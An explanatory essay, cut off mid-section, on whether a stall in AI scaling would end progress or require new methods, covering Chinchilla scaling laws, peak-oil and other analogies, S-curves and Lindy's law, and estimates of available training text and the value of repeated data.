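# Would stalled scaling end AI progress, or would it call for new methods?

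## What scaling means and what would count as a stall

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means building bigger models, training them on more text and using more computing power to do so. That growth may not last, because text, chips, electricity and money are limited. If scaling stalled, AI progress might end, slow down or continue by other means. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

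Language models make unpredictable mistakes and can go off track during long tasks. Researchers also dispute whether further scaling would fix these faults or whether a different method is needed. The two disputes are easy to confuse, partly because "plateau" has several meanings.

### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and large models have many billions of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model works through a very large body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training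 a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor. In his view, most other techniques in modern AI make use of the intelligence that this simple process produces.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, so lower is better. At a loss of 1.8, the model is about as uncertain as someone guessing among six equally likely tokens. Researchers also report this number, here six, as the model's perplexity.

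Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A good approximation is 6 × parameters × tokens. For every token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameter then takes four more operations.

Compute also goes into two later activities, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. RL is further training that rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks, such as a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. Inference is the use of the model after training, and it can take a lot of compute when the model writes out long reasoning before it replies. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the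 RL stage at all. This matters because, according to Bengio and colleagues, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra inference compute.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates pretraining loss to model size, amount of data and compute. The best-known one comes from the AI laboratory DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this curve to their final losses:

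L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The published constants, which were fitted to the models and text of 2022, are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because even that predictor can't be certain what a writer will put next. The model term, A/N^α, is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Both shrink slowly. Halving the model term takes nearly 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens.

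Because the penalties add up, a developer with a fixed compute budget does best to keep them in balance. In 2022, most developers had not done this. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text. By the formula, its model term was about 0.05 and its data term about 0.25. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Its predicted loss is 1.94, compared with 1.99 for Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

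The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now often exceed it because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheaper to run than a large one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists Meta's Llama 3 8B at 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,875 per parameter.

Suppose only 15 trillion tokens of text existed. The table shows what the published formula gives for larger and larger models.

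| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Model term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 9 × 10^24 | 0.074 | 0.084 | 1.848 |
| 1 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | 0.034 | 0.084 | 1.808 |
| 10 trillion | 9 × 10^26 | 0.015 | 0.084 | 1.789 |
| no limit | no limit | 0 | 0.084 | 1.774 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.040, and the next lowers it by 0.018. The loss never falls below 1.774, however large the model. At a trillion parameters, doubling the data would help about twice as much as doubling the model for the same compute, so a shortage of data could make extra compute less useful.

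The size of the effect is much less certain than the table suggests. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. One cause was that the data exponent had been rounded from 0.2849, and the missing digits matter at these sizes. The other was that the fitting procedure had stopped too early, which the DeepMind researchers confirmed. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had used 20. The corrected fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, and it restores the ratio of 20.

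With these constants, the data term at 15 trillion tokens is about 0.032, well under half the earlier figure. The model term hardly changes. A halt in the growth of data would therefore matter less than the original paper implies, though the new estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 1293 on B.

Both fits also use data from models with at most about 16 billion parameters, trained on at most about 500 billion tokens, far below the sizes in the table. The formula has no term for better text or a better training procedure, either of which would change the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for approaches with higher exponents.

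### Four claims behind the word "plateau"

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) cites OpenAI's record of falling loss as evidence that there is no plateau. Other people use "plateau" to mean different things, and evidence about one kind of plateau may not apply to the others.

People who say scaling has stalled sometimes mean that growth in training data or compute has stopped or slowed sharply. This is a stall in the strict sense. Training data stalled this way before 2022 because developers chose not to increase it. GPT-3 and Gopher both trained on 300 billion tokens, yet Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Chinchilla then improved on Gopher with no increase in compute. In each case, ability rose while one input stayed fixed, but another input grew, so neither case shows what would happen if all inputs stalled at once.

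A different claim is that inputs still grow but each addition yields less than the scaling law predicts. The law already includes diminishing returns, such as the drop from 0.040 to 0.018 in the table, so they are not evidence for this claim. A trillion-parameter model would depart from the law if its loss were, say, 1.83 when the formula predicted 1.81. Besiroglu and colleagues found a similar departure in the DeepMind data, where a few large models trained on very little text had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute. Models with a better balance of size and training text followed the curve, so the departure did not indicate a general limit.

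Whether a result falls short also depends on which scaling law we use, because a model could fall short of one law's prediction but match another's. *Skaling* (2026) offers a newer formula that mostly extrapolates better than the Chinchilla form. In one comparison, its error on the most distant predictions was 1.57, compared with 9.82 for the Chinchilla form. In another, the errors were nearly the same, at 2.32 and 2.46.

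Loss can also keep falling while useful ability does not improve. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection, including the mathematical part, but it scored 32.0% on college mathematics questions against Gopher's 37.0%. It also did worse in econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. These gaps are small, the scores are not far above the 25% expected from random guessing, and Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. The results show little more than that a model with lower loss can be worse at a particular skill.

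The reverse also happens, and on a larger scale, when capability rises while pretraining loss stays about the same. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from RL. Among open-weight models, Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that capability at a constant loss rose about half as fast as the best such models improved overall (95% interval of 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

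The broadest claim, and the one most people care about, is that ability has stopped improving. It is also the hardest to establish. In late 2023 sceptics could point to Google's Gemini Ultra, which used an estimated five times the compute of GPT-4 but scored nearly the same on benchmarks. This did not establish a stall, because the two models came from different companies and Google may have had weaker methods at the time.

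Tests also have a maximum score, so results can level off because the test has no harder questions left. More fundamentally, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, like the degrees on a thermometer, so claims about "hitting the wall" lack a proper scale.

The available measures do not show ability levelling off. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the group's capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after an acceleration in April 2024 as in the two years before. A later Epoch AI study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics. The exact factor deserves little weight, because Lewis's objection applies to an acceleration as much as to a plateau, but the finding that scores kept rising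 is much more reliable.

### Two arguments about the limits of scaling

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out most of the dispute early on. In Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, an invented Skeptic and an invented Believer debate whether larger models will lead to human-level AI. The Skeptic has two separate arguments, which he tends to mix. One of them, the argument from exhaustion, runs as follows:

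1. The growth of training data and compute will stall.
2. Progress in AI depends on that growth.
3. Nothing else can take its place.
4. Therefore progress in AI will end.

Patel's Skeptic roughly extrapolates that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 FLOP of training. At 20 tokens per parameter, that means about 6 × 10^17 tokens, which he estimates is 100,000 times more than exist. A few twofold gains in efficiency would not close that gap. He doubts that a new model design would either, since it would have to be a bigger advance than all the progress from the language models of the 1990s to those of the 2020s.

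The premise that progress depends on growing inputs can be true to different degrees. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post giving one person's estimate, attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs and spending on data. If that is anywhere near right, most progress would continue through a stall, at least at first. The first two premises would then imply that progress will slow, but not that it will end.

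The argument that progress will end, rather than just slow, assumes that nothing can replace the missing inputs. Patel's Believer disputes this, arguing that once a model solves a hard problem one time in a hundred, RL can reward that success. The success rate climbs to ten in a hundred, then ninety, and developers move on to harder problems without needing more human text. The Skeptic replied that nobody had shown that RL raises a model's underlying abilities. That was a fair point in December 2023, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is now evidence against it.

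A better defence of the premise is that the substitutes for more compute may also need scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. In his invented numbers, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. If many improvements are like that, a stall in compute would also limit the gains from the algorithms that were supposed to make up for it.

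The Skeptic's other argument, from stubborn weaknesses, does not need a stall at all:

1. Current models have certain weaknesses, such as unreliability and poor persistence on long work.
2. More data and compute, with the same methods, will not remove them.
3. A weakness that scaling does not remove needs a different method.
4. Therefore overcoming these weaknesses needs new methods.

This could be true even with unlimited text and electricity. The Skeptic's comparison was that no amount of jet fuel will get an aeroplane to the moon. His examples from 2023 were a model that could name Tom Cruise's mother but not her son, and GPT-4's 1.7% success rate on a test of real programming tasks. The Believer answered that chimpanzees have worse failings, and that a primate brain three times the size, with some refinement, overcame them.

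It is hard to establish which weaknesses scaling will not remove, because a weakness can look permanent when researchers have increased only one input. In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Chinchilla, which had fewer parameters than Gopher but was trained on more text, later scored 43.6% on the test to Gopher's 29.5% when neither model saw worked examples first. But when Hoffmann and colleagues sampled 25,000 passages from Chinchilla, they found them about as toxic as Gopher's, despite Chinchilla's lower loss.

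In a middle case, a weakness would shrink as slowly as the terms in the scaling law do. More compute would remove it in principle, but a new method might be the only affordable way to do so.

"Slows" and "ends" describe the pace of AI progress, while "needs a new method" describes how that progress would happen. Someone may believe that reliability needs a new technique and still expect that technique next year. Patel's forecast shows how easily these conclusions can be confused. He gave a 70% chance that "scaling + algorithmic progress + hardware advances" would produce human-level AI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right. A new method that rescued a stalled programme could count as algorithmic progress, and so in the Believer's favour, even if the Skeptic had been right that scaling alone was not enough.

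The two arguments can also reinforce each other. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a stall in compute could delay the methods needed to fix the stubborn weaknesses.

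## Peak oil and other analogies for running out

People who argue about whether AI will run short of training data often compare data with oil. "Peak oil" is the idea that oil production must reach a maximum and then decline because the supply is finite. The American geologist M. King Hubbert (1956) made the idea famous in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* by forecasting when production in the United States would peak. He got the date right, and for almost four decades production fell as he had expected, but it then rose above its old record.

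### Hubbert's model

Fossil fuels took about 500 million years to form, so Hubbert treated the supply as fixed. US crude oil production grew by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Ten doublings multiply output about a thousandfold, which would turn the 100 million barrels of 1903 into 100 billion barrels a year, more than any fixed supply can support for long.

He then considered a graph of production against time. Production starts at zero and must return to zero when the oil is gone, and the area under the curve equals all the oil ever produced. An estimate of that total therefore limits the shapes the curve can take. Hubbert put the US total at 150 billion barrels, of which companies had already produced about 52.5 billion. Production was still rising, but it had to peak soon to leave enough oil for a long decline. He concluded that the peak would come in about 1965.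 A total of 200 billion barrels would delay it only until about 1970.

Hubbert drew these curves by hand. He later based them on the logistic equation, according to Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*. The equation helps to explain why the date moves so little:

P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

P is annual production, Q is the amount produced so far, U is the total that will ever be produced, and k is the growth rate at the start, when hardly any oil has gone. Production peaks when Q reaches half of U. Output in 1955 was 2.42 billion barrels, which is enough to work out k for any assumed total. The equation then gives these peaks:

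| Assumed total (billion barrels) | Year of peak | Peak output (billion barrels a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1964 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 1972 | 3.1 |
| 300 | 1983 | 4.2 |

These results are rough because they rely on a single year's output, but the first two dates are close to Hubbert's. Doubling the total from 150 to 300 billion barrels delays the peak by only 19 years.

### The peak, the decline and shale

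US oil production peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels. Hubbert's higher curve had predicted a peak of 3 billion in the same year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*, so he was right about the date and somewhat low on the amount. Production then fell until 2008, when it reached 1.8 billion barrels. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* calls his forecasts "prescient", and they also implied that the country would depend more on imports. Some official estimates of the US total were far higher than his. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists a 1963 US Geological Survey estimate of 650 billion barrels. Producers had extracted 239 billion by the end of 2021.

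The decline ended when companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which uses high-pressure fluid to crack shale and other dense rock so oil can flow out. Production averaged 10.96 million barrels a day in 2018 (US Energy Information Administration (EIA), *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018, surpassing the previous record*, 2019), compared with 9.6 million in 1970 (Hart Energy, 2018). Output has since risen further, and the EIA forecasts an average of 13.8 million barrels a day for 2026 (*United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026*, 2026).

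Deming, whose article is partly a polemic against Hubbert's politics, concludes that the theory was flawed from the start. Hubbert's forecast looks more accurate if we count oil from dense rock separately. That oil made up around 60% of US production in 2018, according to Enerdata's *US crude oil production increased by 17% in 2018*. The rest came to about 4.4 million barrels a day, less than half the 1970 peak, so the decline he forecast did happen to most of the oil he had in mind.

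Hubbert's main error was to treat the recoverable total as fixed. The amount of oil underground is effectively fixed, but the share producers can recover depends on technique, and in 1956 it was only about a third. Hubbert knew this, but he judged that better recovery would make little difference within 10 or 15 years and would mostly slow the decline afterwards. That judgment was reasonable for dating the peak but badly wrong over 60 years.

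Hubbert's own paper included a warning that new techniques can revive production. Most early oil discoveries in Illinois came between about 1905 and 1910, and production then declined for 25 years. In 1937 companies began exploring with the seismograph, and by 1940 production had reached a second peak, about four times as high as the first. Hubbert also described Ohio, where production had peaked in about 1896 and slowly declined. Deming notes that Ohio also passed its old record, in 2019.

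The model also has no term for price. US crude averaged $84 a barrel from January through August 2026, up from $65 in 2025. The EIA reports that companies in the two largest basins of the Permian region, in Texas and New Mexico, needed about $63 and $69 a barrel to cover their costs, and that they responded to the higher price by drilling more. Demand also affects production. Deming cites Pennsylvania's anthracite coal, whose production followed a nearly symmetrical Hubbert curve because customers stopped wanting it, though plenty remained in the ground. A bell-shaped curve is therefore weak evidence that a resource has run out.

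### Sutskever's "peak data"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, applied the idea to AI in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). He reasoned that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet". In a transcript of the talk, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, he also calls data "the fossil fuel of AI" and says the field has "achieved peak data".

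Sutskever was forecasting the end of one method, pretraining. He said that the existing data would still take developers quite far, and he named three things people were trying next: agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own; synthetic data, which models generate themselves; and extra inference compute. He said pretraining was only the first thing researchers had worked out how to scale. He also showed a graph of brain mass against body mass in which humans' extinct relatives lay on a different slope from other mammals, and he took this as a precedent for finding a new kind of scaling. According to Dastin, he said that superintelligent machines "obviously" lie ahead. A year later he called the period from 2026 onward another age of research (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

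Sutskever accepted only part of the argument from exhaustion. He agreed that one input, data, had stalled, but he thought something could replace it. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor point out in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that his commercial interests had changed. He had reason to promote scaling while OpenAI was raising money. Later he led Safe Superintelligence, which had much less capital than its rivals, and had reason to tell investors that scale was no longer decisive. They also thought it premature to declare scaling dead, because nobody had shown that developers had tried many new ideas for continuing it and failed. This doesn't make Sutskever wrong about data, but it is a reason not to treat his talk as inside information.

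### Where data differs from oil

Four months before the talk, *Time* had published an argument against this kind of forecast, *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?* (Ferguson and Levin, 2024). Ferguson and Levin argue that data, like oil, comes in grades that differ in how hard they are to extract and refine. Before the 1973 oil embargo, only the cheap sources of oil were worth using, but higher prices later made others worthwhile. Likewise, AI companies began with clean text that was free to download. Much more data is in private databases, raw video and badly scanned pages. Archives have never digitised most of their printed material, and nobody records the hand movements of surgeons, for example. Ferguson and Levin accept that the industry is about to run out of *cheap* data, but expect the value of better AI to pay for the rest.

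The analogy is weakest on depletion. Oil production falls after a peak because each barrel can be burned only once, whereas text can be reused after training. "Peak data" therefore means that the supply stops growing, and a developer could train next year's model on at least as much text as this year's. In the Chinchilla formula, the data term would stop shrinking but would not grow again. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* suggests that Sutskever was probably thinking of a different limit, the knowledge that models can extract from the text, which copying does not increase. That is a better version of his claim, but it still describes a plateau rather than a decline.

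Models also differ from oil in that they can make more of what they consume. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. It used a lot of computation to find good moves, trained on them, and could then find better ones. The newsletter AI Snake Oil argued in 2024 that this works because Go is a self-contained world, and that it would not work in most fields. It also said that developers were using synthetic data mainly to fill specific gaps, not to replace human text in bulk. Self-generated data is limited in this way, but it can be useful outside games. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, explains that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 through RL on an existing model's own attempts at hard problems. The new information comes from checking the answers, so the method is most useful where checking is possible.

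Substitutes exist in both cases, but the history of oil suggests that they are hard to predict. Hubbert spent much of his paper on nuclear power. He calculated that 358,000 tonnes of uranium would match the energy in all US fossil fuels, and he assumed that reactors able to breed their own fuel would become standard fairly soon, which did not happen. US oil production rose again because of a better way of extracting oil. Sutskever's list of agents, synthetic data and inference compute could be wrong in the same way, even if something does replace growth in data.

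The claim that rising prices will bring out more supply is harder to apply to training data. Refineries can use shale oil much as they use any other crude, but a transcript of a poor video cannot replace a good textbook. Even very large sources can yield little usable text. YouTube has about 150 billion minutes of video, yet AI Snake Oil estimates that its speech comes to far fewer than the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3, even before filtering removes perhaps nine-tenths of it. The Chinchilla formula also implies that each extra token helps less than the last, so a developer who already has a lot of text may not be willing to pay more for the next piece. At some point, better algorithms would be a cheaper way to improve the model.

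The oil record also doesn't show that recovery was inevitable. Oil prices quadrupled after the 1973 embargo, yet US production kept falling until 2008 because high prices were not enough without a technique that worked. Someone who forecast in 1975 that high prices would soon restore production would have waited more than 30 years. In the meantime, the United States could import oil, but AI developers have no equivalent because Sutskever's "one internet" already covers the whole world. The new oil was also more expensive to extract. Ferguson and Levin themselves describe producers turning to "increasingly expensive means", and AI Snake Oil predicts the same for data, partly because copyright holders now want payment. The oil case therefore gives good grounds for doubting that a shortage of data would end progress, but much weaker grounds for expecting progress to continue at the same speed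 or cost. Oil's recovery also depended on a new method.

### Processors, airliners and the moon

Computer processors offer a more encouraging precedent. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also needed less power, so manufacturers could fit more of them on a chip and run them faster without overheating it. This trend, called Dennard scaling, ended when transistors became so small that too much current leaked through them, and clock speeds levelled off at around 3 to 4 GHz, as *Dennard Scaling Ended and Everything Changed* explains. Manufacturers turned to chips with several processing cores, and highly parallel graphics chips later became the basis of modern AI. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Laws* compares this with the dispute about AI, noting that anyone who judged processors by clock speed alone would conclude that progress had stopped.

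The comparison supports continued AI progress only if some other input can replace growth in pretraining. With processors, adding cores greatly sped up programs that could be split into parts but did little for those that had to run step by step. AI may have a similar division between tasks whose answers can be checked and tasks whose answers can't. In December 2024, Narayanan and colleagues found that OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 had made large gains on mathematics and physics exams, smaller ones in biology and almost none in English.

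Whether Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, has stalled depends on the measure. The count has kept rising, but the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, according to the magazine Asterisk. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* argues that the law will end eventually, but that people have wrongly announced its end many times, so the next person to do so should offer better evidence. A later review of that work's hardware predictions, *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, found that performance had risen very fast even though memory chips were improving only about twofold per decade.

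Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s, and nothing comparable to the multi-core chip has changed that. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, but AI Snake Oil argues that the main reason was economic, since airlines cared more about fuel than speed. It says the stall in clock speeds was also partly a business decision, because manufacturers had concluded that going faster was too costly and mostly pointless. The airliner analogy therefore applies to AI only if buyers no longer want to pay for greater ability. There was some evidence of this in 2024, when companies were releasing smaller, cheaper models and GPT-4o cost a quarter as much to use as GPT-4. But interest in better models continued, and scores on Epoch AI's capability index have risen faster since April 2024 than before.

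Carlini gives a related example, the US moon programme. NASA's share of federal spending was 0.1% in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. Someone extrapolating from the mid-1960s might have expected a moon base. Within five years the share had halved, and it never recovered. As with the airliner, no raw material had run out. The programme lost funding, and the same could happen to AI to the extent that its progress depends on investors who have yet to earn a return.

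### Towers, balloons and rockets

Another analogy concerns the method itself rather than inputs or demand, so it belongs with the argument from stubborn weaknesses. It compares language models to a tower built to reach the moon. A taller tower gets closer, and a hot-air balloon gets closer still, but only a rocket can get there. Carlini, a security researcher who once believed this comparison, now rejects it. Known physical laws explain why towers and balloons can't reach the moon, but nobody has found such a law for language models, which have repeatedly passed the limits that people, including Carlini, expected them to hit.

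To support a conclusion about language models, the tower analogy needs a specific barrier that more of the same method could not overcome. Vacuum tubes had such a barrier, since physics rules out fitting a million of them into a square inch, and computers passed that density only because engineers invented the transistor. Without a comparable barrier for language models, using the analogy means assuming that they have a tower's limits. Still, a limit could exist without anyone having identified it. Carlini expects that something will eventually stop exponential improvement but says he has no idea what. He concludes that human-level performance within a few years and a five-year plateau are both possible.

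### S-curves and Lindy's law

Another common argument is that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The cumulative total in Hubbert's logistic model has this shape. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander calls the argument technically true but of little use. His example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets. Each generation followed its own S-curve, and the next took over when it reached its limit. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because no one had enough reason to pay for the next type.

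The early part of a sigmoid gives almost no information about its ceiling. On a logistic curve, the percentage shortfall from a pure exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. At 5% of the ceiling, the curve is only 5% below the exponential, a gap far too small to notice in most measurements of AI. This is why people who forecast a plateau from the shape of a trend so often do it too early. Alexander's examples include repeated official forecasts that growth in solar power was about to level off.

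Alexander gives first place to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). The paper fitted a sigmoid to data from METR, an AI evaluation organisation, on the length of tasks that models complete half the time. It proposed that the underlying models had already plateaued and that improvements in reasoning had kept overall ability rising for a while. According to Alexander, the next model released did not follow the curve. The paper's stated main aim was to locate the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, rather than to forecast accurately. But the two aims are hard to separate, because a logistic curve reaches exactly half its ceiling at its inflection point.

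For a trend that we do not understand at all, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which says that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the era of scaling from 2019 and so expects about seven more years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about signs of alien technology, defines the law precisely as an expected remaining life of aT for something that has lasted for time T, where a is a constant. This gives a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a trend of age T lasts at least t more years is (T/(T + t))^n, for some constant n.

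Alexander's 22% comes from n = 1, since 1 − 7/9 is 0.22. With that value, the median remaining life is seven years and the average is infinite. For the average to be seven years, n must be 2, which raises the chance of an end within two years to 40% and lowers the median to about three years. The result depends just as much on the starting date, which Alexander says should be the last change in the trend. If Epoch AI is right that progress accelerated in April 2024, the trend was only two years old when he wrote, and even with n = 1 the chance of a change within two more years was 50%.

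Lindy's law also requires the risk of ending to fall with age. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) explains that this can happen with new technologies because most fail early and those that people widely adopt tend to last. If endings come from random outside events, the risk doesn't depend on age. If a process wears out or consumes something finite, the risk rises with age. Growth that needs ever more data, chips and electricity looks at least partly like that last case. In 1956 US oil production had been growing for about 97 years, and Lindy's law with n = 1 would have given a 13% chance that growth would end by 1970. Hubbert did better because he knew something about the supply. Alexander likewise says that understanding a process is the best way to forecast it, and he offers the law only as a default.

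A more general objection applies to every analogy that relies on a new S-curve arriving in time. AI Snake Oil argues that AI researchers have always been bad at predicting how far the current approach will go, what will replace it and when. The historical cases don't establish a typical wait either, because the length depends on which examples are chosen. The wait was about 27 years for the seismograph in Illinois and 38 years for shale in the country as a whole, and no new technology has yet broken the airspeed record.

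The objection is strongest on timing. Before they had the seismograph, geologists knew that the whole Illinois basin might hold oil, and in 1956 Hubbert could forecast a third round of discoveries there because companies had not yet explored the deeper rocks. Sutskever had a similar reason for confidence about AI. People learn from far less data than language models do, which suggests that better ways of learning are possible. He predicted that future systems would also understand things from limited data and would not get confused, but he declined to say how or when.

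## Limits on training data and computing power

The argument from exhaustion assumes that growth in training data and compute will stall. This is already partly true of data, because good public text is scarce, though developers have several ways to stretch or replace it. Compute is still growing quickly, and how long that continues depends on electricity supply, chip production and investment.

### How much text exists

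Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They used the size of Google's index to estimate that the searchable web has about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or roughly 1,750 tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the searchable web holds about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

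Much of that text is poor, and the researchers judged that developers could use only 10% to 40% of it without weakening their models. But developers can train on the same text several times, which the researchers counted as equivalent to having up to five times as much unique text. These adjustments roughly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest datasets of the time held about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the full stock of 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. The forecast therefore gave 2028 as the median date for a training run that uses the whole stock, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Such a run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers trained on more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla rule, as many do, the date would come about a year earlier.

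A larger estimate of the available text does little to postpone the date when it runs out. Including closed platforms and private messages would raise the unfiltered stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens but delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Paying people to write more would not help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Villalobos and colleagues still did not expect the shortage to end progress, because they thought other kinds of data and more efficient training would probably overcome it.

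The forecast period has now begun, but leading developers often keep the size of their datasets secret. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If all that compute had gone into pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, a tenth of the effective stock. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) instead uses 600 tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, the same compute would use about 220 trillion tokens, more than half the stock.

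Public text has probably not run out, but the best of it is much scarcer. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered dataset, contains less than 2% of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It has 3.8 trillion tokens, but a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion by the Chinchilla rule. Even four passes over the filtered text would supply only about 15 trillion.

### Repeating good text

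In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as valuable as fresh text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the effect more directly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for between one and 16 passes, then worked out how much fresh text would have given the same loss. The value of a repeated token is

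η = (F − U)/(D − U)

where U is the number of unique tokens, D is the number of training tokens including repeats, and F is the amount of fresh text that gives the same loss in one pass. If repeats are as good as new text, η is 1, and if they are worthless it is 0.

A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four or five passes when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The older figure of four passes is therefore about right for some models but too strict for those trained on many more tokens per parameter.

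Repeating text in training leads to a higher loss than using the same amount of fresh text. The increase depends on the number of extra passes multiplied by the number of parameters and divided by the number of unique tokens, so repetition harms larger models more. On a fixed collection of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fit puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, beyond which extra compute makes the model worse.

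This is a harsher limit than the Chinchilla formula implies, since in that formula a larger model always helps a little. If it held for the largest models, a stall in data would eventually make additional pretraining compute useless. But the experiments used small models and one fixed training recipe, and other recipes can get more out of the same text. Mohri and colleagues adjusted weight decay for each model, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorisation. Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, was still improving after about 150 passes through the data, though loss eventually rose in some of their larger runs.

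*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that larger models did best with more repeats of scarce code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text. This seems to contradict the finding about size, but in these experiments the total amount of training text grew with the model. Chai and Xiong find that the best number of repeats can rise or fall with model size, depending on which quantities the researcher holds fixed.

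Some developers already repeat text on this scale. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained on four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, 2.28 trillion tokens in all. Their developers preferred this to a single pass over a larger but lower-quality collection.

### Using worse text

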